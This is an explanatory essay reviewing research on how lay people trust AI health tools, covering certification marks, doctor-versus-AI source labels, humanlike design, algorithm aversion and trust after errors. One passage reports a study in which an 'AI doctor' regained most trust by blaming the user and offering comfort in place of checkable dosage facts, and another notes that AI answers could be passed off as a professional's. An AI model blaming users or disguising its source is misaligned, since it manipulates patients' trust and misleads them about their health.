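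Liu and Liu propose that regulators judge a system by what it enables people to do and ignore how its maker describes it. This seems right in principle, since someone with a headache gets much the same kind of advice from a chatbot as from a symptom checker. They also propose tiered certification, with stricter requirements where a mistake would be more serious, harder to reverse or likely to affect more people. They acknowledge that some of their proposals haven't been tested in practice.

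Users may assume protections that don't exist. Liu and Liu warn that people can take a chatbot's empathy as a sign of professional accountability or legal confidentiality. In the United States, the main health privacy law generally applies only to health care organisations, insurers and their business partners, so many conversations with consumer chatbots fall outside it.

### From "certified" to "accurate for me"

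A 70-year-old woman with dark skin who sees an official-looking mark on a mole app can conclude that the app will be accurate for her only if five other things are also true.

A certification mark is a reliable guide only if it is genuine. Scharowski and colleagues mention products that carry the CE mark without meeting EU standards, and few shoppers know how to look up a certificate.

A certification mark is evidence that a self-diagnosis app is accurate only if the certifier assessed its accuracy. The Digital Trust Label does not cover diagnostic accuracy, so an app could earn it and still often be wrong.

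The assessment must also cover how a patient uses the app at home. Regulators may clear the software as an aid for dermatologists, who choose which moles to photograph, take good pictures and can overrule the result. A patient photographs whatever worries her, in bathroom light, and can't confidently overrule the result.

The tests behind a certification mark need to have included enough people like the user. As with Google's skin app, a good average across all users can hide poor results on darker skin, and users can't tell this from a mark for the whole product.

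Certification is only useful if the version on the user's phone is the one that was certified. The Digital Trust Label lasts three years, with two further audits in that time, but developers can update an app in an afternoon. The problem is worse for language models, which companies replace often. Liu and Liu list changes after launch as a separate risk and propose periodic audits and reports of harm to handle them.

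Even if all five are true, she has learned only how often the app is right for people like her, not whether it is right about this mole.

### Why an honest mark is still worth having

Despite these problems, users have reason to consider certificates because they have very little else to guide them. App-store ratings, for example, don't reliably indicate whether an app is clinically sound or safe. A certificate that depended on accuracy could greatly improve their choice of tool.

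In a hypothetical set of 100 symptom checkers, 40 give the right triage advice 90% of the time and the other 60 do so half the time. Someone who picks one at random gets the right advice 66% of the time on average. An auditor tests them all and, making a few mistakes, certifies 32 of the good ones and 6 of the poor ones. Someone who picks a certified checker then gets the right advice about 84% of the time, compared with 55% for an uncertified one. Lay people without a tool were right in 47% to 62% of cases in the triage studies mentioned earlier, so certification in this example separates tools that are well worth following from tools that are hardly better than a lay person's own judgment. If the auditor had tested only encryption, and good and poor checkers passed equally often, the certified ones would be right 66% of the time, the same as the rest.

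People in the experiments trusted labelled systems more and were more suspicious of unlabelled ones, which would be justified only in the first case. Lay users can't tell the two cases apart by looking at seals in an app store, so it matters who awards the seals. In the Swiss survey, 49% wanted the government to do it, 37% a non-governmental organisation and only 5% a company. In the interviews for *Bridging the Communication Gap* (2025), many participants also wanted a central body to issue AI labels. An independent auditor has one less reason to certify bad products, but can still measure the wrong thing.

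Scharowski and colleagues recommend putting performance figures on the label or beside it. They also point out that a seal that is either present or absent can't warn people about poor products, because a product without one may have failed the audit or never applied. A graded label, like those for energy efficiency, would identify poor checkers, but the law would have to require it on every checker because developers of poor ones are unlikely to volunteer.

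## Whether the advice seems to come from a doctor or a machine

A certificate is an endorsement of a whole tool, but a single piece of advice can also seem to come from a doctor or a machine. Suppose a woman messages her clinic about a cough and is told it can wait a week. Her doctor may have written the reply, or a language model may have drafted it for the doctor to send. *People over trust AI-generated medical responses* (Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024) lists UC San Diego Health and Stanford Health Care among the first organisations to automate replies to patients' messages.

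Three things could affect how far she believes the reply, and each can change without the others:

- who wrote it;
- who she thinks wrote it, which often depends on a source label (a statement that the advice comes from a doctor, an AI or both);
- how human the tool looks or sounds.

A website can present a chatbot's answer as a doctor's, and an app that shows a doctor's photograph can run entirely on programmed rules. Some experiments vary who or what wrote the advice, while others vary who or what readers are told wrote it, which is why their main results seem to conflict.

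### Doctors' answers and GPT-3's answers

In a 2025 *NEJM AI* study, Shekar and colleagues compared doctors' answers to medical questions with those of GPT-3, an OpenAI language model from 2020. They took 150 questions from HealthTap, a website where registered doctors answer the public, and had GPT-3 answer them too. Four physicians judged whether each GPT-3 answer was accurate, choosing "yes", "maybe" or "no". The researchers classed an answer as high-accuracy if nobody chose "no" and at most two chose "maybe". By that standard, 56% of GPT-3's answers were high-accuracy and 44% were low-accuracy.

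They then picked 30 answers of each kind, plus 30 written by doctors, and ran three experiments with about 100 members of the public in each. Everyone read ten questions and the answers to them.

One group guessed whether a doctor or an AI had written each answer. They guessed correctly for 50% of the doctors' answers, 53% of the high-accuracy AI answers and 50% of the low-accuracy ones, which is about as accurate as chance. They were about as confident when they guessed wrong as when they guessed right.

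Another group imagined being the patient and rated the answers without knowing who had written them. The last three rows show their average ratings on a scale of 1 to 5.

| | Doctors | AI, high accuracy | AI, low accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share who called the answer valid | 81% | 95% | 87% |
| Trustworthy | 3.85 | 4.26 | 4.06 |
| Complete and satisfying | 3.55 | 4.03 | 3.77 |
| Would follow the advice | 3.68 | 4.00 | 3.85 |

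The high-accuracy AI answers scored significantly higher than the doctors' answers for validity, trust and completeness. The low-accuracy AI answers scored about the same as the doctors'. Willingness to follow the advice didn't differ significantly among the three types of answer.

The comparison between the two AI columns matters most for calibration. The physicians thought these answers differed a good deal in quality, but readers' trust was only 0.2 points lower for the worse answers, and readers still called 87% of them valid.

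That result is less alarming than it looks. An answer counted as low-accuracy if three physicians chose "maybe" and the fourth chose "yes", so the category includes doubtful answers as well as wrong ones. The physicians who sorted the answers also seem to have known that an AI wrote them. In a side experiment, physicians who knew the source rated the AI's answers as less accurate than the doctors', while a separate group who didn't know found no significant difference. Distrust of AI may therefore have led the physicians to label some answers low-accuracy that the public was right to see little wrong with.

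The doctors' answers were also a weak benchmark. One, about taping fingers for American football, is full of misspellings, and another repeats the patient's whole question before recommending a neurologist. Readers found the doctors' answers harder to understand than the AI's (3.97 out of 5, against 4.58 and 4.48). So the experiment shows that people liked GPT-3's writing better than quick replies doctors typed on a website, but not that they would prefer it to their own doctor.

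GPT-3 is also far behind the chatbots people use in 2026, so the 44% figure is not a useful guide to how often a current chatbot is wrong. Shekar and colleagues argue that their findings about readers still apply because newer models also make things up. That seems right, with the caveat that users now meet wrong answers less often. Those wrong answers are at least as well written as GPT-3's, and nothing suggests that lay readers have become better at spotting them.

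### The same advice under different labels

*Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice* (Reis, Reis and Kunde, 2024) reports two experiments with 2,280 people in total, with analysis plans registered in advance. Everyone read the same four exchanges, in which someone asked about quitting smoking, a colonoscopy, agoraphobia (a fear of situations that are hard to escape) or acid reflux and got a reply. ChatGPT had drafted the replies, and a physician had checked and edited them. The researchers varied only the stated source, telling one third of the participants that the replies came from a doctor, one third that they came from an AI, and one third that they came from both.

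People rated the advice as less reliable and less empathetic when the label mentioned AI. In the first experiment, the difference in reliability was about 0.28 standard deviations. This is roughly equivalent to a person who saw the doctor label giving a higher rating than a person who saw the AI label 58% of the time, compared with 50% if the label made no difference. In the second experiment, whose 1,230 participants were representative of the UK by age, gender and ethnicity, people were also less willing to follow advice labelled as involving AI, by at least 0.31 standard deviations. The label did not affect how easy they found the advice to understand.

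Advice labelled as coming from both a doctor and an AI scored no better than advice labelled as coming from an AI alone, although "both" was the only true label of the three.

Doctors can lose trust in the same way. In *Public Perception of Physicians Who Use Artificial Intelligence*, 1,276 adults rated a physician as less competent, trustworthy and empathic when the description mentioned AI use. Average willingness to make an appointment fell from 3.61 points to 3.16 if the physician used AI for diagnosis, and to 3.32 even if the physician used it only for administrative work. A clinic that discloses its AI drafts may therefore lose trust that it would have kept by not mentioning them.

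These effects are probably larger in experiments than they would be in a patient's inbox, because patients who overlook a line of small print under a message can't react to it. Reis and colleagues excluded about one in ten of the people who finished their second experiment for failing to identify the label correctly afterwards.

The label also made little difference to whether participants saved a link to the service that had supposedly produced the replies, which they could do at the end of the second experiment. Of those who thought it was a doctor's service, 19.3% saved the link, compared with 18.5% for the AI and 22.9% for the combination, and the AI services did not differ significantly from the doctor's. Saving a link takes little effort, so this shows curiosity more than trust, though curiosity is enough to get someone to open a chatbot.

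### Both at once

So people prefer an AI's answers when they don't know who wrote them, but rate advice lower when they think an AI was involved. Sun, Ma and colleagues (2025) tested both effects in one survey. They collected 75 health questions with answers from certified professionals, then had GPT-4 write answers of similar length. Each of the 142 participants read six answers, either all by professionals or all by GPT-4. Three were labelled "human professional" and three "AI", regardless of who wrote them. The table shows average trust on a scale of 1 to 5.

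| | Labelled human professional | Labelled AI |
|---|---|---|
| Written by professionals | 4.01 | 3.76 |
| Written by GPT-4 | 4.07 | 3.87 |

Trust was 0.22 points lower when an answer carried the AI label and 0.08 points higher when GPT-4 had written it. The earlier experiments do not really conflict, because Shekar's readers saw no label and were reacting to the writing, while Reis's participants all read the same words and were reacting to the label.

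The effect of the label is better established than the effect of the actual writer. In the survey, the writer had a significant effect overall, but it was small and wasn't significant among answers labelled as human. The effects were about the same for general health questions, questions about symptoms and questions about treatment. About nine in ten participants were aged 18 to 34.

People most trusted answers written by GPT-4 but falsely attributed to a professional. A dishonest developer could easily exploit this, since readers can't tell GPT-4's answers from a professional's. Sun and colleagues note that rules such as the European Union's AI Act increasingly require labels on AI content.

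Even when advice has no label, people's ratings of it can be related to who they think wrote it. In *Artificial intelligence vs. human expert*, licensed mental health clinicians were about as accurate as chance at guessing whether an expert or an AI had written a piece of psychological advice, but they gave higher ratings to the pieces they believed an expert had written. They may have rated the advice highly because they thought an expert wrote it, or guessed that an expert wrote it because they liked it.

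### What this means for someone who opens a chatbot

Someone who asks ChatGPT about a headache knows that the answer comes from a machine, so the bottom right-hand cell of the table applies. The AI label lowers trust and the AI's writing raises it a little, which gives a score of 3.87, only 0.14 points below the score for a professional's answer under a professional's name. Knowing that advice comes from an AI makes people trust it slightly less, but their trust is still well above the middle of the scale.

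He probably trusts it more than these averages suggest. The label experiments recruited people whether or not they would ever ask a chatbot about their health. He chose to ask one, and KFF's March poll found far more trust in AI among users than among non-users.

The label is also not much use as a warning, because it doesn't depend on whether the answer is right. Suppose it lowers how often people follow a tool from 80% to 75%, for right and wrong answers alike. If the tool chooses correctly between two options 90% of the time, then by the formula from Schoeffer and colleagues, the label lowers users' accuracy from 74% to 70%. If the tool is right only 30% of the time, the label raises users' accuracy from 38% to 40%.

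Of the label experiments described here, only the one by Shekar and colleagues included answers of differing accuracy. The researchers told each of the 100 participants at the start that all the answers came from a doctor, an AI, or a doctor assisted by AI, regardless of who had written them. People trusted high-accuracy AI answers significantly more with the doctor label than with either of the others. The label made no significant difference to trust in low-accuracy AI answers.

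Shekar and colleagues think a doctor's name and a good answer reinforce each other. But the AI label also reduced trust in the good answers without reducing trust in the poor ones, which is the opposite of what a warning should do. Only about 33 people saw each label, and the labels had little effect on most of the other ratings, so the pattern could be chance. The study would be worth repeating with a current model and a few thousand people, since the result bears on whether AI labels protect anyone.

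### An AI nurse and a pain in the chest

*Trusting Generative AI for Health Advice* (Landrum, Verma and Kehrberg, 2026) tested whether a more specialised AI would escape the trust penalty, in a preregistered study of 1,502 US adults in July 2025. Participants read conversations in which someone got advice from a licensed nurse, from ChatGPT, or from an "AI nurse", described as a custom system trained on medical data.

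Participants rated the human nurse's advice as more credible (3.53 out of 5) than the AI nurse's (3.13) or ChatGPT's (3.21). The AI nurse did no better than ChatGPT, so describing its medical training did not make it more credible on average. All three sources scored above the middle of the scale for competence.

The experiment also varied whether the advice matched what most people would expect. In a conversation about chest discomfort, the expected advice was to get emergency care at once, and the unexpected advice was to treat acid reflux, because the details made a heart attack unlikely. In another conversation, about diet and cholesterol, the unexpected advice allowed full-fat dairy but cut carbohydrates. Landrum and colleagues intended the advice to be accurate in every version.

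People rated expected advice 3.46 for credibility and unexpected advice 3.12, a difference nearly as large as the one between the human nurse and the AI sources. When they judged whether the patient should take the advice, whether it was expected mattered more than its source (a difference of 0.28 points on a four-point scale, against about 0.15). Unexpected advice lowered ratings more than twice as much for chest discomfort as for diet, and the size of the drop did not depend on the source.

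People were especially reluctant to believe a correct reassurance about chest discomfort, even from a human nurse. This undertrust is understandable, because a needless trip to hospital is better than risking an untreated heart attack. But the same reluctance to believe surprising advice could harm them when a tool correctly warns that a seemingly minor symptom is serious.

People who doubted that they needed doctors, and agreed with statements such as "I understand my health better than most doctors do", rated the AI nurse as slightly more competent than other people did (a correlation of .18), but they didn't rate ChatGPT more highly. Landrum and colleagues suggest that these people like a source with medical knowledge that is outside the medical profession. They also report that sceptics rated the human nurse as less competent, but that correlation (−.08) was not significant. If the finding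 about the AI nurse holds up, it matters most for people who avoid doctors, who could benefit a lot from a good tool but might get no other advice if the tool is bad.

Landrum and colleagues acknowledge that none of the advice in this experiment was wrong. The answers from Reis's and Sun's teams had also passed checks before participants saw them. These experiments therefore show how a label affects trust in good advice, but not in bad advice.

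### Why people mark the machine down

One proposed reason people trust a doctor's advice more than a machine's is uniqueness neglect, an idea associated with research by Longoni and colleagues. Patients think of their own case as special and expect a machine to treat them as an average person. A woman with a headache may think hers is different because she hit her head last month or because her mother had an aneurysm. She may doubt that software would take this into account, but expect that a doctor would.

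A patient's worry that a tool neglects what is unique about her is sometimes justified, as when a chatbot asks no follow-up questions. If people trusted a tool more only when it had asked the right questions, their trust would depend on something related to accuracy. Reis and colleagues suggest telling users that the AI takes their personal information into account, which could increase acceptance. But a developer can make that claim about any tool, including one that ignores most of the user's answers.

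It's unclear how much of the label effect uniqueness neglect explains. Reis and colleagues offer it as a possible explanation but did not test it. Their participants judged advice to strangers, so their own unusual circumstances were not at stake. The results for the combined label also don't fit this explanation well, because a doctor who revises an AI's answer could add whatever the AI had missed, yet people marked the advice down just as much. Perhaps they imagined a doctor who only glances at the text before approving it.

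Reis and colleagues also consider a simpler explanation, that advice from a machine feels cold, which fits the lower empathy scores. One of Sun's participants trusted professionals more because they learn facts in school, whereas an AI learns from all sorts of online material. Others thought an AI knew more than any one person because it drew on more databases. Some people interviewed by You and colleagues minded that nobody would be held responsible for an app's mistake.

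These explanations call for different remedies. Better questions would address the worry about uniqueness, and published accuracy figures would address the worry about knowledge, but neither would help someone who wants a person to hold responsible.

### A doctor's photograph

A tool can also look like a doctor without claiming to be one. In their 2022 trial, Kopka and colleagues gave 494 US adults without professional medical training a description of a man with itchy, scaly skin between his toes. This is athlete's foot, and an expert panel had judged that he could treat it himself. Participants decided whether he needed professional care, saw the result screen of a mock symptom checker that always contradicted them, and then decided again. The screen showed a photograph of a young male doctor, an icon representing AI, or a company logo. The humanlike design did not raise trust.

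Most people (77.7%) changed their answer to match the app. The rate was 79.4% with the doctor, 76.4% with the AI icon and 77.5% with the logo. Average trust scores were almost identical, at 4.5 out of 7 in all three groups. People had noticed the pictures, since 97% could say afterwards which one they had seen.

The similar rates don't prove that a photograph has no effect. Given the statistical uncertainty, the doctor's photograph could have moved the rate from 77.5% to anywhere between about 70% and 87%. But an effect large enough to determine whether a symptom checker succeeds seems unlikely.

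People readily changed their answers when the app disagreed, including 19 of the 34 who had said they were 100% certain. The 307 who first chose self-care were right by the panel's standard, so the app gave them wrong advice, along with a made-up diagnosis of psoriasis. Only 72 of them kept their answer (a relative self-reliance of 23%). The 187 who first chose professional care were wrong, and 149 of them adopted the app's correct advice (a relative AI reliance of 80%). The share of people with the right answer fell from 62% before the advice to 45% after it.

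Those figures make the participants look worse than they were. Seeing a doctor about athlete's foot is harmless, as Kopka and colleagues point out, so someone with little reason to prefer either answer might as well agree with the app. Participants saw one mild case that wasn't their own, had only two options, and could earn about 24 cents for a correct final answer. They couldn't enter symptoms or test the app on anything else. Real patients can be harder to sway. In a clinic waiting-room study that Kopka and colleagues cite, most patients kept their own view of how urgently they needed care after using a symptom checker.

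### A human voice

Röthlingshöfer, Löffler and colleagues (2026), in *What's the Difference?*, tested speech instead of pictures. Their 81 participants in Germany each read eight short cases, chose one of three diagnoses and rated their confidence. They then heard a spoken recommendation, which matched their choice in half of the cases and contradicted it in the rest, and chose again. The voice was warm and expressive in four cases, with audible breaths and hesitations ("ähm"), and flat and mechanical in the other four.

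People changed their diagnosis in 45.7% of cases when the AI contradicted them and in 1.2% when it agreed. An expressive voice made no significant difference to how often they changed it, how confident they were or how long they took to decide. They rated the expressive voice as warmer, more human and more trustworthy, but not as more competent, which may be why it didn't affect their decisions.

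The test of voice is weaker than these results suggest, because participants thought both voices sounded fairly artificial. A real human voice might have a larger effect. The researchers did not register their plans in advance, and 85% of the participants were under 35.

Röthlingshöfer and colleagues conclude that their participants showed confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that supports what one already believes. Their main evidence is that participants' confidence, measured on a seven-point scale, rose by almost a full point when the AI agreed with them and fell by only 0.09 when it disagreed. But the second figure averages two groups. People who kept their diagnosis after a contradiction became less confident (by 0.36), while those who switched were slightly more confident in the new diagnosis than they had been in the old one (by 0.24). It isn't obvious that either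 group was unreasonable.

A user can reasonably become more confident when an AI agrees with them. Suppose a user picks the right diagnosis out of three 60% of the time, an independent AI does so 80% of the time, and both split their mistakes evenly between the two wrong diagnoses. When they agree, they are right 92% of the time. When they disagree, the AI is right 67% of the time and the user 25%, so the user should always switch, and switching in 45.7% of disagreements would be too little. If the AI is right only 40% of the time, the user is right in 56% of disagreements and the AI in 25%, so the user should never switch.

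The experiment can't distinguish these situations because the researchers, who aren't medical professionals, wrote the cases from an artificially generated dataset and scored no option as correct. So the 45.7% shows that a spoken recommendation influences people a lot, but not whether they were right to follow it. The danger that Röthlingshöfer and colleagues describe remains, because a user who wrongly thinks her symptoms are harmless will become surer of it when an AI agrees, whichever voice it uses.

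Other research has found effects of human-like design, but in a different setting. Kopka and colleagues describe an experiment with a medical decision aid that was right 67% of the time, in which a doctor's picture raised trust and how often people followed the advice. In another experiment they describe, people trusted a human-like system less than a technical one while both were reliable, but their trust in it fell less steeply as reliability got worse. Kopka and colleagues think that such effects appear only when people use a system repeatedly and can judge how accurate it is. If so, a doctor's picture would have little effect the first time someone uses a symptom checker, and would matter more once they had seen it make mistakes, because they would lose less trust in it after those mistakes.

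## Errors that users see and limits that the tool admits

A mistake can lower a user's trust only if the user thinks the tool has made one. In experiments on trust after errors, researchers often show participants the right answer straight after the machine's, so participants don't have to detect the error themselves. Someone using a tool at home to check a headache may never find out the right answer.

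### Unnoticed errors and imagined ones

If a symptom checker mistakes a migraine for a tension headache, a user whose pain fades by morning won't notice the error. A user who wrongly believes that migraines always start with flashing lights may think the checker has made a mistake when it correctly suggests migraine.

The two kinds of misjudgement can hide each other. In an invented example, a tool gives a user 100 answers, and 80 of them are right.

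| | Looks right to the user | Looks wrong to the user |
|---|---|---|
| Tool right (80) | 72 | 8 |
| Tool wrong (20) | 15 | 5 |

The user counts 13 mistakes in 100 answers and puts the tool's accuracy at 87%, close to the actual 80%. But 8 of those 13 answers were right, and the user missed 15 real mistakes. If the user stops trusting the tool on complaints like those 13, they will mostly be rejecting good advice, and they will have learned nothing from the mistakes they missed.

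Even people with some training sometimes accept wrong answers from automated tools or reject correct ones. In *Trade-offs in Social-Norm Framings for Health Chatbots* (2025), community health workers in India accepted a chatbot's right and wrong answers at nearly the same rate when the scenarios were fairly clear. In *Artificial Intelligence‐assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence*, doctors examining the gullet disregarded correct indications from an AI system in nearly 16% of cases.

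Lay users can come to think a tool is wrong in four main ways, none of them fully reliable. The most persuasive is probably a doctor who disagrees. Ding and Wang (2026), in *Generative Artificial Intelligence (AI)–Assisted Self-Diagnosis and the Patient-Physician Relationship*, interviewed 48 people in China who had asked an AI about symptoms. One had radiating pain, and the AI suggested it could be shingles. The first doctor saw no rash and recommended a breast examination. A second doctor later confirmed that shingles can cause such pain, and no breast disease was found. The patient lost some trust in the first doctor, but might have thought the AI was wrong if they had not seen the second.

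The illness may also develop in a way the tool didn't predict. A rash that appears two days after a chatbot ruled out shingles is good evidence that the chatbot was wrong. Such changes are weaker evidence against triage advice, because "stay at home and watch for a fever" can be the right advice for someone who then gets a fever.

A user who tries a second tool may get a different answer. If the two answers can't both be true, at least one tool is wrong, but the user doesn't learn which.

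Finally, the advice may contradict what the user already believes. Checking for this takes no effort, so people probably do it most, but the check is only as reliable as the belief. The experiment with the AI nurse showed that people find surprising advice less credible even when it is accurate.

### Watching a forecast miss

The best-known research on errors that people do notice is more than a decade old and concerns forecasting, not illness. *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) reports five studies in which people forecast real outcomes and could earn money for accuracy. In the first, 361 people played an admissions officer who predicts how well business students will do from their test scores, interviews and other information. A statistical model used the same information. Some participants first watched the model make 15 forecasts, some made 15 themselves, some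 did both, and some did neither. Those who watched or made forecasts saw the true result after each one. Everybody then chose whether the model's forecasts or their own would decide their pay for the next ten students.

The model was the better choice, because its forecasts of a student's class rank were off by about 23 points on average, on a scale of 0 to 100, while the participants' were off by about 27. But people who had watched the model make forecasts were less likely to choose it than people who had not. Those who saw both sets of forecasts were among the least likely to choose it, although 83% of them, across the five studies, had seen the model do better.

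A larger study, in which 1,036 people ranked US states by number of airline passengers, shows roughly how big the effect was. The counts come from *Reproducing the original findings*, which reran the analysis on the original data and got the published numbers.

| What people saw before choosing | Chose the model |
|---|---|
| No forecasts | 145 of 267 (54%) |
| Their own forecasts | 157 of 261 (60%) |
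| The model's forecasts | 111 of 253 (44%) |
| Both | 106 of 255 (42%) |

Seeing the model's errors reduced the share of people who chose it by about 15 percentage points, but more than four in ten still chose it, so "abandon", the word people often use for this finding, is too strong. More strikingly, the participants' own errors were almost twice as large as the model's, but seeing them didn't make people any less willing to bet on themselves. Average confidence in the model fell from about 3.7 to about 3.35 on a five-point scale, while confidence in their own forecasts stayed between 2.8 and 2.9. Most people who had seen the model's errors bet on themselves even though, on average, they still had more confidence in the model.

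They may have done so partly because they didn't want a model to replace them. People chose the model more often when the alternative was a stranger's forecasts, though that comparison is between two separate studies.

Self-diagnosis differs from these tasks in important ways. A forecast of a rank is almost never exactly right, so anyone who watched the model repeatedly saw it miss and could see by how much. A diagnosis is usually either right or wrong, and the user rarely learns which. The participants also had to choose a single forecaster for all rounds, whereas someone using a symptom checker can follow its advice about a rash and ignore its advice about a cough.

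### How well the finding has held up

Rerunning the original analysis shows that the calculations were right, but it can't show that new participants would behave the same way. Dietvorst and colleagues did run the airline study twice, the second time with more people, because some similar earlier studies had given weaker results.

Later studies by other researchers have mixed findings. Leffrang, Bösch and Müller (2023), in *Do People Recover from Algorithm Aversion?*, had 87 people make a series of forecasts with a good algorithmic adviser that gave some bad advice. They did not find that people turned away from the algorithm right after the bad advice, and reliance seemed to grow over time. With 87 people, the study could easily have missed a moderate effect. Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, report that people often prefer an algorithm's judgement to a person's.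 This fits the 2015 results better than the two titles suggest, since a slight majority of the people who had seen no forecasts also chose the model. People may begin with a fairly good opinion of algorithms and lower it after seeing them make mistakes.

How harshly people judge an algorithm's errors may also depend on what they consider normal. Tariq, Fugelsang and Koehler (2025), in *Using conventional framing to offset bias against algorithmic errors*, had 594 people read about a college whose admissions officer or admissions algorithm had failed to spot 16 of 30 students who would never graduate. When the story presented human officers as the usual method, people rated the algorithm's failure at 5.01 on a six-point scale of seriousness and concern, and the same failure by a human at 4.23. When the story presented algorithms as the usual method, the gap was smaller, with ratings of 4.91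 for the algorithm and 4.60 for the human. Across this and a second study (1,199 people in all), the bias against the algorithm sometimes disappeared, and when people recommended which to use in future, it could reverse and favor the algorithm.

Doctors are still the usual way to get a diagnosis, so people probably lose more trust in a symptom checker than in a doctor who makes the same mistake. If that is because people see checkers as new, the difference should shrink as more people use chatbots for health, whether or not the chatbots are accurate enough to justify the trust.

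### Easy mistakes and early mistakes

Some errors reduce trust more than others. In two older experiments, people searched for targets with an automated aid that sometimes erred. When the aid erred on targets that were easy to spot, people trusted it less and disagreed with it more on the difficult ones, where they needed it most, and they performed worse overall. People whose aid erred only on difficult targets didn't react as strongly. Misses and false alarms had similar effects.

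This matters a good deal for lay users, because mistakes about easy things are nearly the only ones they can recognise unaided. A man of 70 will notice if a checker asks whether he might be pregnant, but not if it gives too little weight to his blood pressure tablets. It is fairly safe to assume that a person who gets easy things wrong will get hard things wrong too, because people generally learn easy things first. The assumption is less reliable for software. A checker with a clumsy questionnaire may still be good at recognising a heart attack, and a chatbot that never writes anything silly may miss one.

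The evidence that early errors weigh more is thin. Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey found that when people supervised an automated system, its failures affected their trust more strongly than its correct recommendations did. That would explain why trust is slow to build and quick to fall, but it doesn't show that early errors matter more. In an experiment on content moderation, a classifier made mild or severe errors at the beginning, at the end, at random points or not at all, and both timing and severity affected trust. In a small student experiment published by the Berlin University Alliance, participants rated an AI system as more trustworthy after an early error than after a late one. The timing made no difference to how far they followed its advice, and the errors may have been too subtle for most people to notice.

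One explanation is that an early error leaves time for trust to recover before the questionnaire. A self-diagnosis tool may not get that time, because a user whose first result looks absurd can delete the app.

### When an "AI doctor" gets it wrong

*Are you willing to forgive generative AI doctors?* (Chen, Luo and Yin, 2025) tested how a bad answer affects trust in health advice. Its 512 participants were in China, and nearly all had used an AI doctor at least five times. They rated their trust in the AI doctor, read a conversation about fish oil in which its advice conflicted with what they already knew, and rated their trust again. They then read the same conversation with an added reply meant to regain their trust, and gave a third rating.

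A single bad exchange about a food supplement lowered average trust from 5.35 to 3.19 on a seven-point scale. An attempt to repair trust raised it to 3.88, restoring roughly a third of the loss.

The fall is large, but some of it may not be due to the error. Participants gave their first rating before reading anything and their second after reading a conversation that contained an error, and no group read an error-free conversation for comparison. Every group that saw the error also saw an attempted repair, so the recovery might partly reflect answering the same three questions again. Participants were also reacting to advice that contradicted them, which is not quite the same as wrong advice.

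The researchers varied the repair in three ways. The reply attributed the error either to inaccurate information in the AI system or to the user supplying too little information. It offered either comfort ("I'll always be here with you, supporting and protecting your health") or facts about dosage. It came from either a human-like doctor or an ordinary chat window. Attributing the error to the system, offering comfort and using the human-like doctor each raised trust by 0.2 to 0.3 points.

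The results for specific combinations are more worrying than these averages. Trust recovered most, to 4.38, when a human-like doctor blamed the user and offered comfort, and least, to 3.36, when a plain chat window blamed the user and offered facts. Chen and colleagues conclude that AI doctors need not always accept full responsibility. This may be correct as advice on winning back trust, but the most effective reply did not make the next answer more likely to be right, and it offered comfort instead of the facts about dosage, which a user could have checked.

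*Mitigative Strategies for Recovering From Large Language Model Trust Violations* tracked trust for longer, though with trivia questions. In it, 68 people read a language model's answers to 20 questions. The third answer was wrong, and trust dropped at once, then recovered quickly at first and more slowly later. Trust recovered the same way whether the system showed confidence scores, explained what it could do or let people give feedback. Participants' belief in the individual answers came back much faster than their trust in the model, and some still distrusted it after a long run of correct answers.

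Pareek and colleagues (2024) point out that making a tool more accurate after an error often fails to fully restore trust, and can only help users who can detect the improvement. For example, if a woman stops using a symptom checker because it misjudged her father's chest pain, its developer has no obvious way to show her that the problem has been fixed.

People may also doubt that software improves. *Exploring trust factors in AI-healthcare integration*, a review, describes two studies in which patients thought a person could learn from mistakes and an AI system could not. Developers can counter that belief with a label. *Preventing algorithm aversion* reports five studies, with 1,167 people doing financial or health tasks, in which participants used an algorithm more when it was labeled as "learning". The label would be fair if developers measure the tool's accuracy after each update, but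 on a tool that never changes, it would make people forgive mistakes that will happen again.

None of these health experiments compares a missed illness with a false alarm. The old target-detection result, that misses and false alarms damaged trust about equally, is a poor guide here because a missed target on a screen doesn't harm the person looking at it. A missed illness probably reduces trust far more than a false alarm does when the user finds out, but users may discover missed illnesses far less often.

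### Fifteen moles and no answer sheet

The skin-lesion study by Ventura and colleagues is more like home use, because its 418 participants never learned which predictions were wrong. Each participant saw one of five sets of 15 predictions. Every set included a confident prediction that was right and a confident one that was wrong, but the AI system's error rate differed between sets. For each case, participants rated their trust in the prediction and estimated its accuracy. The researchers then measured calibration in six ways, each based on the gap between those ratings and the system's actual performance.

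The set of cases explained on average 30.6% of the variation in case-by-case calibration, while the information people received beforehand explained 3.2%. Ventura and colleagues infer that participants noticed differences in quality between the sets, and that the cases people see matter more than advance information.

The 30.6% of variation in calibration that the case set explained is weak evidence that people learn from cases, because it seems to result partly from how calibration is calculated. Suppose the system is right on 11 of the 15 cases in one set and on 8 in another, and everyone rates their trust at 70 out of 100 whichever set they see. People with the first set will be about 3 points off and people with the second about 17 points off. The set would then explain nearly all the variation in calibration, even though nobody had noticed a difference in accuracy. In the study, the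 set explained only 6.4% of the variation in trust itself, hardly more than the advance information did (5.4%), which fits this explanation.

The study also tested the effect of admitting the tool's limits by telling some participants that small changes to a photograph, such as rotating or blurring it, could greatly change the prediction even though the mole was the same. This was the only kind of advance information that affected calibration with any consistency, and even then case-by-case trust differed from that of the least informed group on only three of the six measures. Trust was also higher among people who read the warning, at 73 out of 100 compared with 67 in the least informed group, possibly because a developer who volunteers a weakness can come across as honest. However, these participants had also seen two example predictions, and they didn't differ significantly from a group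 that saw the same kind of examples without the warning, so the effects can't be attributed to the warning alone.

The researchers found no evidence that calibration improved with practice, but they couldn't fit a reliable statistical model of calibration over time, so they can't rule out an improvement. Trust fell by about 3 points over the 15 cases, and the decline was no longer significant once they accounted for the advance information.

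Practice was unlikely to help, because participants saw only the scores, the highlighted image and the mole before the next case appeared.

### Confidence figures, hedges and disclaimers

If users can't see a tool's errors, the tool might at least indicate where errors are likely. It can give a confidence figure with each answer, hedge in words ("I'm not sure, but..."), or carry a general disclaimer that it may be wrong and is no substitute for a doctor.

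Suppose a tool gives 100 answers, of which 80 are right, and marks 30 as uncertain. If it places the marks well, they might cover 14 of the 20 wrong answers and 16 right ones. A user who follows the unmarked answers and asks a pharmacist about the rest will then follow 6 wrong answers instead of 20. If the marks fall at random, they will cover only about 6 of the wrong answers, and the same user will follow about 14 while asking the pharmacist just as often. A disclaimer under all 100 answers doesn't help the user decide which ones to check.

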